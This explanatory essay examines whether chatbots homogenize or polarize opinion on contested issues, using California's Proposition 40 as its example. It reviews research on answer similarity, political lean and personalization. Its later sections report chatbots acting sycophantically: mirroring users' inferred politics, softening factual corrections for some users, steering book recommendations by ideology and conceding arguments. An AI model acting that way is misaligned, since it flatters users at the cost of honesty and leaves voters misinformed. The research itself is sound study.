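# How Chatbots' Framing of Controversies Affects Public Opinion and Epistemic Diversity

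## What would it mean for chatbots to homogenize opinion?

Opinion homogenizes when the spread or variety of views across a population falls. Critics have feared this from many earlier ways of distributing information. Chatbots are an obvious concern because a few companies' systems now answer questions for a large share of the public, and if the answers are alike, the people who rely on them may come to think alike. But a chatbot that adapts its answers to each user could instead push people's views further apart. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, ask whether large AI models will "homogenize or fragment" culture and society, and compare the question to an older dispute. Max Weber feared the sameness that economic and bureaucratic rationalization would bring, while John Stuart Mill expected trade to acquaint people with other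 ways of life.

### One question, asked many times

On November 3, 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of the state's billionaires. Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) reports that voters were using chatbots to research the 14 propositions on the ballot. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them. Suppose that 100,000 Californians, an invented number, asked a chatbot about Proposition 40 in the last week before the vote. What would happen to their views as a group?

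Each chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text. According to Farrell and colleagues, the model estimates how probable different sequences of words are and generates text by predicting which words come next. Human raters also score its outputs, and developers use the scores in further training. So the 100,000 voters are consulting a handful of models, each with one training history.

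Most of these voters would get a default answer, the kind a chatbot gives when nobody has told it to take a side. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, similarly distinguishes in its published guidance between what Claude does by default and behaviors that users, or businesses building on Claude, can switch on. Defaults can change. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who went through his ballot with ChatGPT, told it that an earlier attempt to discuss politics had been refused. This time, NPR reports, ChatGPT ruled out telling him how to vote but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. A default like that lets the user decide how to vote, but somebody or something still has to choose which facts to include.

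Proposition 40 was a contested issue, meaning a question on which informed people disagree over facts, values or both. Its drafters expected it to raise around $100 billion over five years, while researchers at the conservative-leaning Hoover Institution put the initial gain closer to $40 billion. *Billionaire Tax Explained*, from the California Budget & Policy Center, attributes most of that gap to different assumptions about how many billionaires would manage to cut their residency ties with the state. No estimate could settle whether a state should tax accumulated wealth, or whether to reserve nine-tenths of the money for health care when housing and child care were also short of funds. Party loyalty was little help to voters because the measure split Democrats, as Kaplow reported in *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom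 led the opposition, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna backed the tax, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026).

Framing is the choice of facts, words, emphasis and order in presenting an issue. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in *Proposition 40* (2026), its official analysis for voters, that the tax would probably bring in tens of billions of dollars over several years. It also estimated that the state might then lose somewhat less than $1 billion a year in income tax, for instance because some billionaires would leave. A chatbot could open its answer with the tens of billions for health care, or with the point that the money would run out after a few years while the losses might continue. Both openings are accurate, but they could plausibly leave a hurried reader with different impressions.

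The official wording of the loss changed from a "likely" loss of "hundreds of millions of dollars or more per year", in an earlier letter from the Legislative Analyst's Office, to a "possible" loss of "less than $1 billion per year" in the ballot summary. A loss of $700 million fits both phrases, though the first reads like a minimum and the second like a maximum. The change from "likely" to "possible" is more than framing, because it changes the stated probability. In a review of research on linguistic framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) call framing powerful but add that its effects are not inevitable, since people can reframe an issue for themselves.

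### Average, spread and accuracy

Researchers could ask the 100,000 voters how strongly they support Proposition 40, from 0 to 10. The spread of opinion is how far apart their views are. Researchers usually measure it by the standard deviation (SD), the typical distance of individual values from the average. If the average is 5, the SD is 2, and views follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the voters fall between 3 and 7.

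Epistemic diversity is the variety of claims, explanations and viewpoints in a set of answers or a population, and the SD may not reflect it at all. Suppose half the voters end up at 2 and half at 8, but all of them argue only from revenue and departing billionaires, because those were the two considerations in the chatbot's answer. Opinion is widely spread (an SD of 3), yet voters no longer discuss the likely court challenges or the difficulty of valuing private companies. Partisan polarization, the distance between the average views of rival parties' supporters, differs from both. It can grow while the overall SD stays the same, if views within each party converge as the parties move apart.

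The week of chatbot answers could change the average level of support, the spread of support, or accuracy, meaning how closely people's beliefs match the truth on factual parts of the issue, such as whether the revenue would be temporary. Each of these can change without the others. If an enthusiastic tone raises everyone's support by half a point but teaches them nothing, only the average changes. If equal numbers of people at 2 and at 8 move a point towards the middle without learning anything, only the spread shrinks. If voters learn that the revenue would be temporary but nobody's support changes, only accuracy improves.

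This independence is limited when the view is itself an estimate of a fact, such as how many billions the tax would raise. The average squared error then equals the squared gap between the average estimate and the truth, plus the variance (the square of the SD), so accuracy measured this way cannot change unless the average or the spread does.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) illustrates why influence on individuals is poor evidence of homogenization. In this experiment, participants discussed a dilemma with an LLM and then wrote advice about it. Their advice resembled their own LLM's messages more than it resembled comparable messages they had not seen, and the shared vocabulary was clearest among ChatGPT users. But the researchers detected no convergence across participants, although they could have missed a small one.

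### A simple model

The link between one person's change of mind and the spread across a population is easiest to see in a formula:

**new view = (1 − w) × old view + w × a**

Here *a* is the view the answer supports and *w* is the weight the user gives it, from 0 (ignoring the answer) to 1 (fully adopting its view). A voter at 3 who reads an answer supporting 7 and gives it a weight of 0.2 moves to 3.8.

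Researchers who study advice measure *w* by dividing the distance the person moved by the distance between the person's first view and the advice, in this case 0.8 by 4. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) applies the measure to AI advice and interprets *w*/(1 − *w*) as how precise the person takes the advice to be, relative to their own prior view. At *w* = 0.2 the ratio is 0.25, so the voter treats the chatbot's answer as a quarter as precise as their prior view. The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first view, because the divisor is then near zero.

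*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets and 17,296 people, found that people moved 32% of the way towards an advisor's view when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. A *w* of 0.2 is modest by comparison. It seems a reasonable illustration for politics, where people presumably hold their views more firmly than they hold a numerical estimate.

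To get from one voter to the population, take the variance of both sides. Multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. So if everybody uses the same *w*:

**Var(new) = (1 − w)² Var(old) + w² Var(a) + 2w(1 − w) Cov(old, a)**

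Suppose the initial SD is 2, so the variance is 4, and *w* = 0.2. If the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, *a* does not vary, and the last two terms are zero. The new variance is 0.64 × 4 = 2.56, so the SD falls to 1.6.

Suppose instead that the voters and the weight stay the same, but each answer exaggerates the user's distance from the average by half. A voter at 7, two points above the average, gets an answer supporting 8, and a voter at 3 gets an answer supporting 2. Var(a) is 1.5² × 4 = 9 and the covariance is 1.5 × 4 = 6. The three terms add up to 2.56 + 0.36 + 1.92 = 4.84, so the SD rises to 2.2.

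| What the answers support (*w* = 0.2; old average 5, old SD 2) | New average | New SD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, for everyone | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 7, for everyone | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Each user's own view | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Each user's own view plus 2 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Each user's distance from the average, enlarged by half | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Views as varied as the users' own, handed out at random | 5.0 | 1.65 |

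(The figures ignore the ends of the scale.)

The first two rows have the same SD, so a uniform answer narrows opinion by the same amount whatever its slant. Even a scrupulously balanced chatbot could homogenize a population's opinions without shifting their average.

In the last row, opinions converge even though the answers are as diverse as the public's views, because users receive them at random. Randomly assigned answers would need an SD of 6 to keep the SD of opinion at 2, but the highest possible SD on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5. Diverse answers therefore preserve the spread of opinion only if they correlate with users' existing views.

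Whether chatbots homogenize opinion is an empirical question that depends on how similar their answers are and on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a user's existing leanings, leaving the user "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

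The model simplifies in at least two ways. The same words can produce a different *a* for different readers, since a supporter and an opponent of the tax can read the same balanced summary and each find their own side stronger. The weight *w* also differs between people. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21, with recommendations from an AI. The weight they gave the AI was about 0.03 lower for every ten points of extra confidence in their own judgment, on a scale of 100, and about 0.03 higher for every ten points of extra belief in the AI's accuracy. If the people with the most extreme political views are also the most certain, a uniform answer will mostly move people with moderate views, and the SD will fall by less than the formula predicts.

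### How to read the studies

People who ask a chatbot about a tax differ from people who don't. They may be younger or less decided, so simply comparing the two groups would mix those differences up with the chatbot's effect. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning people either to use the chatbot or to a control group that doesn't. Any later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce must then come from the chatbot.

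*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) gives an example of how people's opinion of a conversation can be a misleading measure of its effect. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how to split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another participant, or with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither kind changed how they split the money.

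Studies report shifts in opinion in two units, one of which is the standard deviation (SD). In the second row of the table, the average rises by 0.4 points, or 0.2 SD. The SD figure can be compared with a result from a study that used a seven-point scale. If opinions follow a bell-shaped distribution, a shift of 0.2 SD moves the average person above 58% of the original group.

The other unit is the percentage point, which is used for shares of people. Proposition 40 failed, with 53.8% against it when 83% of the votes had been counted, according to Inquisitr's *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects* (2026). On that count, a switch from no to yes by four in every hundred voters would have reversed the result. Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants' accuracy on a fact-checking task rose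 from 63.3% to 80.0% after they saw an AI's answers, a gain of 16.7 percentage points, or 26% of the starting level. The AI in that task was always right, whereas *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

Changes in the spread of opinion are hard to detect. With 150 people in each of two groups, sampling error alone can easily make their standard deviations differ by up to about 16%. A fall from 2 to 1.6 would be just large enough to detect. Detecting a 5% fall would take more than 1,500 people per group, so a small experiment that finds no narrowing rules out only a large narrowing.

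Even a solid laboratory effect changes public opinion only if people see the answers, the answers are similar and persuasive, and the change lasts. If every voter read an answer supporting 7 and gave it a weight of 0.2, the share of voters above the midpoint would rise from 50% to about 60%. If only one voter in ten asked, the rise would be one percentage point instead of ten. If half of that faded before polling day, roughly half a point would be left, and if rival chatbots leaned in opposite directions, perhaps nothing would. The spread of opinion would also shrink very little, with the SD of the whole electorate falling from 2 to 1.96 if one voter in ten got the same answer, set at the average opinion.

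On the eve of the vote, McQue (2026) wrote in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information. But chatbots compete with everything else that reaches voters. In California, that included a campaign whose main opposition group had raised $333.1 million, according to ABC News.

The remaining link is how views spread between people. A voter who repeats a chatbot's argument at dinner can pass part of the shift in opinion on to someone who never consulted the chatbot, while friends who disagree can reverse some of the voter's own shift. Whether conversation strengthens or weakens the original effect depends on who talks to whom, which network models of opinion are designed to represent.

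## How alike are chatbots' answers on contested issues?

Chatbots' answers vary, so they should narrow opinion less than a uniform answer would. Even when two answers take the same stance, they can support it with different claims. One might favor Proposition 40 because it pays for health care, and another because wealth has become so concentrated. Shared stances matter mostly for the range of opinion, while shared claims matter mostly for epistemic diversity.

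### Why answers might converge

Rival companies train their models on much of the same text. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the largest share of it comes from Reddit and Wikipedia. Models may also learn from text that other models wrote. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) suggest that both could explain the similarity they found between models, but they tested neither explanation.

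Training on human ratings could narrow the answers further. People can't score every output, so developers train a second program, a reward model, to predict the scores. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 people's ratings of each of 750 responses and compared the averages with the scores of six reward models. The two matched less closely among responses that people rated about equally good. If a reward model wrongly scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will push the chatbot towards that answer and away from the other. Some of the weaker match is a statistical effect, because noise accounts for more of the difference between scores when responses differ little in quality.

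A chatbot also usually gives one answer, while a search engine gives a page of links. Suppose 70% of writers open a discussion of Proposition 40 with the revenue and 30% with the departing billionaires. A model that reproduced those proportions would show each opening to many voters. If training then rewards the more common opening, nearly everyone will read about the revenue first, and no user will be able to tell from a single answer that the other opening is missing.

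### Similarity between models

Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Across pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81. Both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in advertising copy for a phone case.

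Any two sensible replies to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they are bound to score higher on similarity than responses to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. For a better comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the responses do converge somewhat, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

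Schaeffer and colleagues also had an LLM label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of responses from 43 of the original study's models. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often they would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but didn't use it as a baseline because they suspected that LLMs had written most of the submissions.

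A more serious flaw for contested issues is that embeddings can score contradictory statements as similar. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarity of 0.94 between the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the statement that he is not. By this measure, an essay for a tax and an essay against it could look nearly identical.

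### Counting claims

Wright and colleagues measured epistemic diversity by counting claims instead, in four steps:

1. **Generate.** They chose 155 topics, including same-sex marriage, affirmative action, and people and events from 12 countries. They combined these with 200 templates such as "write me an essay about", drawn from a collection of realistic requests that Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) published as *IssueBench*. Each of 27 models answered every prompt both from memory and with retrieval, which means looking up documents and giving them to the model as it composes its answer. This produced 1.7 million responses.
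2. **Split into claims.** An LLM broke the responses, three sentences at a time, into 70 million individual claims.
3. **Group by meaning.** Two claims belong together if each implies the other, according to a program trained to judge implication. A claim and its denial therefore end up in different groups. To save computation, the program compared each claim only with the six most similar ones.
4. **Measure.** For each model and topic, the researchers calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use for counting species.

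The formula is:

**D = exp(−Σ p ln p)**

Here *p* is the share of all claims that fall in a given group, and the sum runs over the groups. Suppose a set of answers about Proposition 40 contains only four distinct claims:

| Shares of the four claims | −Σ p ln p | Diversity (*D*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 1.2 |

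Simply counting the different claims would give 4 in every row. *D* is the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the model's actual mix of claims, so a model with twice the *D* is effectively twice as diverse.

Comparing models fairly takes one more correction. A hundred claims may exhaust what a repetitive model has to offer but barely sample a varied one, which makes the repetitive model look better than it should. Wright and colleagues estimated each sample's coverage, the share of the model's whole output that belongs to groups already seen:

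**coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)**

In this formula, *n* is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups that appear once, and f₂ is the number that appear twice. With 100 claims, 20 groups that appear once and 10 that appear twice, coverage is about 80%. The researchers then discarded claims at random until all the models had the same coverage on a topic.

The diversity of answers rose between late 2022 and 2025 in every model family except Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. GPT-5's answers were more than five times as diverse as GPT-4o's. But every model was less diverse than the top 40 pages of a Google search for the topic. The search pages had an average diversity score of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The true gap is probably larger, because the search pages had lower coverage than the models' answers.

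Retrieval added about 657 points to an average diversity score of 940. It helped most on topics where the search results were diverse, such as American ones. Large models scored about 400 points lower than small ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so repeat themselves more. Another possible explanation is that small models make more false claims, which the measure counts along with true ones.

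For eight countries, the researchers compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries, with no significant difference for the other three. All the prompts were in English, so the results don't show what the models would tell someone who asked in Korean or Portuguese.

The search baseline also needs care because few people would read 40 pages about affirmative action. The comparison is between a population whose members read different pages and one whose members ask a model in different ways. If most searchers open the first result, they may see less variety than the baseline implies. The study also measured each model's diversity separately, so two models could both score well while making the same claims. It included no Claude or Gemini models and nothing newer than GPT-5.

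A model that makes thousands of distinct claims across many essays can still repeat itself when it has to pick one thing. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked ten models to write about, quote or name a well-known member of a profession, such as a physicist. In ten attempts at the same prompt, the models averaged between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. Llama 4 chose Stephen Hawking for all 100 of its short articles about a physicist. Together, the ten models named only 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list. Raising the randomness setting changed the prose but hardly changed whom the model wrote about.

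The models could produce many more names than they gave by default. When the researchers kept asking for a different person, the average number of distinct names in ten responses rose from 2.9 to 8.2, and the total across all models rose from 227 to 511. The narrowness therefore comes partly from how people ask. Kirsten and colleagues also found that models from different companies differed when asked to prove Fermat's little theorem. GPT models tended to use one method and Gemini models another.

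None of these tasks is politically contested, and people asked to name a physicist would also often say Einstein. But asking for "the main argument against" a policy is like asking for a well-known physicist, in that many answers are valid but the question calls for only one. The same few arguments therefore seem likely to keep coming up.

### Which side the answers take

Röttger and colleagues measured stance directly with *IssueBench*, which combines 212 political issues with thousands of templates, all derived from real conversations. A typical prompt asks for a blog post or an essay about an issue such as the legalization of marijuana. In November 2024 they gave eight models 1,000 of these prompts per issue and sampled five responses to each. A classifier placed every response on a five-point scale from only positive to only negative.

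In the neutral version, where no prompt asked for a side, GPT-4o-mini took the same position in at least half its responses on 180 of the 212 issues. That position was neutral on 69 issues and positive or negative on 111. Nearly everyone would want some of this one-sidedness, since the issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust. GPT-4o-mini stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion, but it consistently wrote in favor of gender-inclusive language and of reducing carbon emissions, two issues on which Americans are divided.

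The other models responded in almost the same way. The researchers compared models by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two models' responses are distributed identically over the scale and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The least similar pair averaged 0.02 across the issues. The journal version of *IssueBench*, by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), covers ten models from six families and again finds very similar biases.

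Competition between those models would therefore have done little to preserve the spread of opinion, because a user who switched from one to another would have received much the same mix of stances. The stance did vary from one request to the next, but if that variation is unrelated to what users already believe, it does little to preserve the spread either.

Users can override the default through their prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly or entirely positive text on 167 of the 212 issues when the prompt described the issue as good, and negative text on 197 when the prompt described it as bad. People who ask for text supporting a view they already hold will usually get it, which tends to preserve the spread of views.

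On 20 of the issues, the researchers could compare the eight models with American voters, using volunteers' answers to policy questions on a website. On 17 of these, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favor), the models' average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The models were more opposed to the death penalty than Democrats were, scoring around −0.5, while Democrats were almost evenly split at −0.04. The volunteers may not be representative of American voters, and 20 issues may be too narrow a sample of American politics.

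Knowing that a chatbot's answers lean towards one party's voters also doesn't tell us why they do. Röttger and colleagues point out that OpenAI trains its models to "encourage fairness and kindness". That training could lead the models to support same-sex marriage even if no one intended them to take a Democratic position.

A more recent audit by the Washington Post found larger differences between models. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the newspaper put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer gave arguments from the left, the right or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% of its answers and presented both sides in the other 93%.

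All six chatbots gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones, so they differed mainly in how often they took a side. That difference still matters for a voter, who might get an argument for taxing the wealthy from one chatbot and a two-sided summary from another. The audits used different questions and classifications, so comparing them can't establish that models have grown apart since 2024. The Decoder adds that the labels "left" and "right" may be too crude for some questions, where the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus.

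### Why measures of political lean disagree

Many audits give chatbots questionnaires designed for people. Brookings tested seven chatbots in 2025 with the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and the Pew Research Center's 16-question typology quiz. One of them was Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles". Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question and landed in Pew's most right-wing category, "faith and flag conservative". But in the Washington Post's audit, which asked for open-ended answers, half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

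The two tests used different questions and perhaps different versions of Arya. They also set different tasks, choosing an option and writing an answer. By default, many chatbots give several views or decline to answer, which a questionnaire doesn't allow. Brookings repeated the instruction to pick an option up to five times, and most chatbots complied after one or two. Gemini never did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly refused or called its choice arbitrary. A score obtained this way is based on answers that users rarely see.

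In 2023, TechSpot reported that two Princeton computer scientists had rechecked a study that used multiple-choice questions and found a liberal bias in ChatGPT. They found that the study had used an outdated model and that GPT-4 declined to answer 84% of the time.

A questionnaire can miss bias as well as exaggerate it. A chatbot that picks "neither agree nor disagree" on wealth taxes could still write an essay on Proposition 40 that has four paragraphs about hospitals and one sentence about departing billionaires. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, might also change how a model answers well-known quiz statements without changing how it writes essays. That would explain Arya's results, although nobody has tested it.

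A Danish study illustrates how much chatbots' answers depend on the task. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues had several leading models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, respond to statements from Danish voting-advice questionnaires. *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen news release about the study, reports that all the models landed at or left of the center, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative. The researchers then created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose.

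The chatbots recommended the far-left Red-Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing, low-tax Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first for anyone. A general leftward lean can't explain why the chatbots recommended Liberal Alliance so often. For the spread of votes, this concentration on a few parties is more worrying than a leftward lean, because it may steer voters with different views towards the same parties.

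A third measure is readers' own judgments. Westwood and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 Americans, who perceived a left-leaning slant in nearly all of the 24 models tested. Perceived slant reflects word choice and emphasis that a five-point stance scale would miss, but it also depends on the reader. A conservative may see slant in an accurate statement about the climate, while a progressive may see none in an essay that leaves out every opposing argument. Perceived slant is probably the best of the three measures for predicting whether people will trust a chatbot, but it is a poor guide to whether an answer is accurate or complete. It also misses slant that readers don't notice, which may be more persuasive.

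### Where models differ

Chatbots differ most clearly on issues where a developer or its government has a stake. In *IssueBench*, the two issues on which models disagreed most by far both concerned Chinese politics. Qwen often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China and mostly positively about the country's political system, while the American models were more negative.

Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but the evidence is mixed on whether it leans right. Brookings found that Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since 2024, yet Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". In the Washington Post's audit, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered its right-leaning ones. On trans rights, it took only a right-leaning position, which matched Musk's. PsyPost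 reports that Grok answered much like GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on disputed factual claims, including how life on Earth began.

Grok seems to give the same answers as its competitors on most contested issues and to differ on particular topics, some of which xAI chose. In July 2025 a user asked it to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day xAI released a version that answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", changing the default answer for all of Grok's users.

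Changing a chatbot's sources can have less effect. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a few outlets, most of them conservative, but it scored left of center on both of Brookings' quizzes. Its answers come from Perplexity, a general-purpose AI search company, and Brookings found little sign that anyone had retrained the underlying model.

Nearly all these audits asked their questions anonymously. Brookings opened a new chat for every question and turned off the chatbots' memory where it could. This is the right way to measure default answers, but it misses any adjustment a chatbot makes when it has information about the user.

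## Do chatbots tell users what they already believe?

A chatbot that adapts to its user could undo the narrowing effect of similar default answers. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of Proposition 40 both ask whether the tax is a good idea. If the supporter reads mostly about health care and the opponent mostly about billionaires leaving, neither has much reason to move towards the other's view. Mass use would then leave the spread of opinion roughly unchanged, or widen it if people who hear their own side's arguments become more extreme. Voters on each side could also end up knowing different facts about the same tax.

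### Where the agreement comes from

Sycophancy comes partly from training on human ratings. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, attributes it to raters' tendency to prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on thousands of these ratings can learn to agree with whoever is asking rather than to hold any particular opinion. The same training can therefore push a chatbot both towards one widely liked answer and towards each user's own view.

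A chatbot needs some clue to what a user thinks in order to agree with them, and memory of past chats can provide one. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) fed ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on unrelated topics. The answers varied with the politics ChatGPT could infer. Without any personal information, its answers were most like those it gave to left-leaning users.

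Even the wording of a question can hint at a user's politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) covers 30,990 responses from six models. It reproduces the familiar leftward lean, but the answers shifted when the prompt hinted at a user with different politics. Some of the lean that questionnaires measure may therefore be sycophancy towards the presumed views of the researchers who administer them.

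### Simulated users with different politics

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, had one LLM play the user and recorded how others responded. In January and February 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT-4o and with Grok. It took on one of five political identities, from anti-establishment progressive to right-wing populist, and one of three tones (confrontational, curious or sympathetic). It tried to persuade the chatbot without naming its own ideology, and ended the conversation with a code word when it judged that it had succeeded or never would. The researchers ran each combination of identity and tone 100 times.

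*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots converged towards the simulated user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. But the simulated user judged whether the chatbot agreed, and many of the user's positions were easy to accept. On vaccines, the populist user argued that individuals have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal user argued that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety. A chatbot can agree with both without contradicting itself. The simulated users also expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so Bisbee and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound.

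The factual questions at the end of each session are a stricter test, because every user asked them in the same words. One was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT plainly said no in about 60% to 70% of its answers to the populist and over 85% of its answers to centrists and liberals. Grok did so in about 65% of its answers to the populist and 75% of those to liberals. In their softer answers, the chatbots typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. Answers to other factual questions hardly varied. ChatGPT almost always rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good, and its explanation of global warming didn't change with the user's politics.

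Recommendations varied much more. Both chatbots matched news sources to the user's ideology. Grok recommended conservative authors to the populist more than 90% of the time and to the progressive less than 4% of the time. Users who get the same facts from a chatbot may therefore still get very different facts from the books it recommends.

The researchers also looked for adaptation in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They compiled 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and used them to score the user's and ChatGPT's words in 7,674 political conversations from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). They left out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective. When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. Among conversations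 by the same person, the difference was 0.42 points. This is evidence that ChatGPT adapts its wording, but not necessarily its position, because repeating someone's terms may just be a way of staying on the subject.

### Users who state their identity

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested a more direct cue by adding statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" to some prompts. They combined 573 questions about the election with 22 prompt variations and put the resulting 12,606 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. This produced more than 16 million responses, according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

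Every model's answers changed to some degree with the user's stated identity. Gemini models were the most sensitive in the initial analysis, followed by Claude and then GPT models. The answers changed most on questions about the candidates, campaign events and the significance of the election. For some groups, though, the answers stayed close to those given to a user who stated no identity.

A chatbot can change its answer for a user without agreeing more with the user. For instance, it might tell a Hispanic voter more about immigration policy without favoring either candidate's version of it. Cen and colleagues also found that answers drifted over the four months, sometimes abruptly and with no announced update, so users can get different answers for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. All the models date from before July 2024, so the ranking may no longer hold. La Banca reports more direct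 evidence of mirroring from Brazil, where researchers at the State University of Campinas found that models tend to reflect a user's political views when they have been told them.

### When the user argues back

Real people can change their minds during a conversation too. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) recruited 266 adults in the United States to consider everyday controversies, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. Two-thirds of them spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against their view. The rest read a fixed statement of the opposing case.

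On a five-point scale, people who debated the standard chatbot changed their view by 0.12 points more than those who only read the statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's stance moved by 1.2 points. The average gap between person and model halved, from about 3.5 points to 1.7. When the model had personal information about the participant, including their opinions, its stance moved by about 1.5 points. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much.

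The 0.12 is the extra effect of having a conversation rather than reading the statement, which itself changed people's views by an average of 0.75 points. GPT-4o was defending a position the researchers had assigned to it, and on average it ended up closer to neutral rather than on the participant's side. It may have been drifting back to its default as much as shifting toward the participant's view. Either way, a user who argues back is likely to face weaker opposition by the end of the conversation.

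Chatbots may agree more readily with some users than with others. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, reconstructed 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org as conversations with Qwen and Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. By the fifth turn, the models accepted the arguments of left-wing users in 39% of cases, of right-wing users in 15.5% and of radical right-wing users in 3.3%.

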